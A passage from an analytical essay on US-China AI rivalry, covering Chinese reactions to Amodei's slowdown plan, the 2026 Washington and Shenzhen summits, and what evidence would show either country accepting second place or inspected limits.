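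*Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) summarises experts' arguments about the plan. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, of a robotics institute in Shenzhen, said that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people believe its technology will determine the future of civilisation.

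Xiang's objection is fair. The plan would have China cooperate on safety while staying behind, much as the Baruch Plan would have had the Soviet Union accept inspectors while the Americans kept their bombs. Amodei could answer that a pause is safer if the follower has less compute, as Gan's model also suggests. But an arrangement that is easier to enforce can still be unattractive to the country bound by it. Some Western commentators made the opposite complaint, that the United States would lose its lead by slowing down, as in Leavy's (2026) headline, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

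### The talks in Washington and Shenzhen

Twelve days after Amodei's essay appeared, Xi was due to meet Trump in Washington. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) describes a summit that was more ceremonial than substantive, at which Trump showed little fear of AI and Xi said it must develop under human control. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. On the eve of that meeting, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reported that Xi was promoting cooperation on AI. The American and Chinese accounts of the two meetings differ.

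| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, late September | A channel for AI incidents, faster work on military crisis communications and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November | Beijing confirmed the channel and the work on military communications |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | "Joint guardrails" for AI, and human involvement in all military decisions that use AI | Closer communication about AI's security risks, and AI that always stays under human control |

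Despite its name, the "super intelligence" dialogue could be about any kind of AI. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) attributes the November date to the White House as well.

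China's own account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), says Xi talked about the risks of "artificial intelligence", the older term, while Trump called for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". It does not mention guardrails or military decisions.

The next day, Trump said that the two leaders had agreed on "joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese record doesn't mention the military agreement, but it is short, so the omission does not prove that Bessent was wrong. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had already agreed that people, not AI, should control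 the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it will be hard to hold China to the new agreement if only the United States has described it in public.

Neither meeting settled the dispute over chips, which *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists among the large disagreements that remained. The two governments have agreed to talk about accidents, which is useful because it could stop a runaway AI agent from being mistaken for an attack. But talking about accidents doesn't require either side to give up any capability, so it is not a step towards concession.

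### Would the United States concede if it trailed?

Official American statements give little sign that the United States would accept second place. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Trump played down the calls for a slowdown, saying the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". By November he was talking about guardrails and had said of superintelligence that "it may be too super", but he was still speaking as the leader in the race.

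Even Anthropic, a company that worries about safety, treats a narrow American lead as a problem in its two scenarios for 2028. In the first, Washington has tightened its controls, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and China won't have anything similar until 2029 or 2030. The United States uses its lead to set rules for AI and to press Beijing to cooperate. In the second, Washington has left loopholes in its controls and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts its slightly worse models to use faster, sells cheap AI to much of the world and remains a serious threat in cyberspace.

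The second scenario is meant as a warning, even though the United States is still narrowly ahead in it. People who see near-equality as defeat seem unlikely to accept a Chinese lead. In the first scenario, China stays behind but does not necessarily give up. The scenario leaves out the possibility that China might sabotage American data centres to keep the United States from staying ahead. Anthropic expects the contest to continue without a finish line, so the United States would have to defend its lead indefinitely.

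5G mobile networks offer a partial precedent for the United States falling behind. By the late 2010s Huawei led the world in 5G equipment, and no American company made a full range of it. Washington tried to reduce that lead by restricting Huawei's access to American technology in 2019, cutting it off from advanced chip factories in 2020, and urging allies to remove its equipment. American governments were much slower to react when China took the lead in solar panels and batteries, probably because they did not at first regard these technologies as important to security.

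American companies would find it easier to follow. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, because it was good, fast and cheap. If the best models were Chinese, many businesses would use them unless the government prevented it, and American developers would no doubt distil them.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in a letter to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. But they wanted limits on both sides, and the United States was ahead at the time. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a leader who feels secure can be more willing to pause than the state behind it, so the letter is weak evidence of what Americans would accept if they were losing.

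This evidence suggests that the United States, if it were losing, would be at least as stubborn as China. It would probably keep racing, try to deny the leader what it needed, and consider sabotage, as the CNAS report already has. It might accept limits that bound both countries equally. A promise of good treatment from Beijing would be unlikely to persuade Congress to accept Chinese inspectors, so Americans who expect China to accept such a promise from Washington need a reason to think it would.

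### Signs of a real move towards concession

Promises to keep AI under human control are poor evidence that a state would concede, since it can make them and race as hard as before. Better evidence would be a step that requires a government to give something up, or one that shows it is holding back by choice rather than because it lacks chips.

| Sign | What it would indicate | Position in late 2026 |
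|---|---|---|
| Chinese developers have enough chips to train frontier models but choose not to | Following by choice | Large developers had sought out restricted chips abroad |
| Beijing drops its aim of leading by 2030 | Second place has become politically acceptable | No sign of this |
| The party or government calls for slower development | Fear of AI outweighs fear of falling behind | *Qiushi* warned of the danger but did not call for a slowdown |
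| Either country declares its large data centres and lets the other inspect them | Willingness to accept inspected limits | Neither had agreed to this |
| Washington offers chips, technology or limits on its own models in return for Chinese limits | A bargain that China might accept | Washington had just tightened its chip controls |

The first sign, Chinese developers training fewer large models, would be easy to misread. They might be saving chips to serve customers, or training in secret. To rule these out, outsiders would need to know how many chips China had and how it was using them, which is the same information treaty inspectors would need.

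The two governments could usefully start by working out how to get that information. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid progress and to prepare ways of verifying them. Neither side would have to accept a limit first. If China were willing to discuss how to count chips, and the United States were willing to have its own counted, that would be better evidence than anything the two leaders said in Shenzhen.
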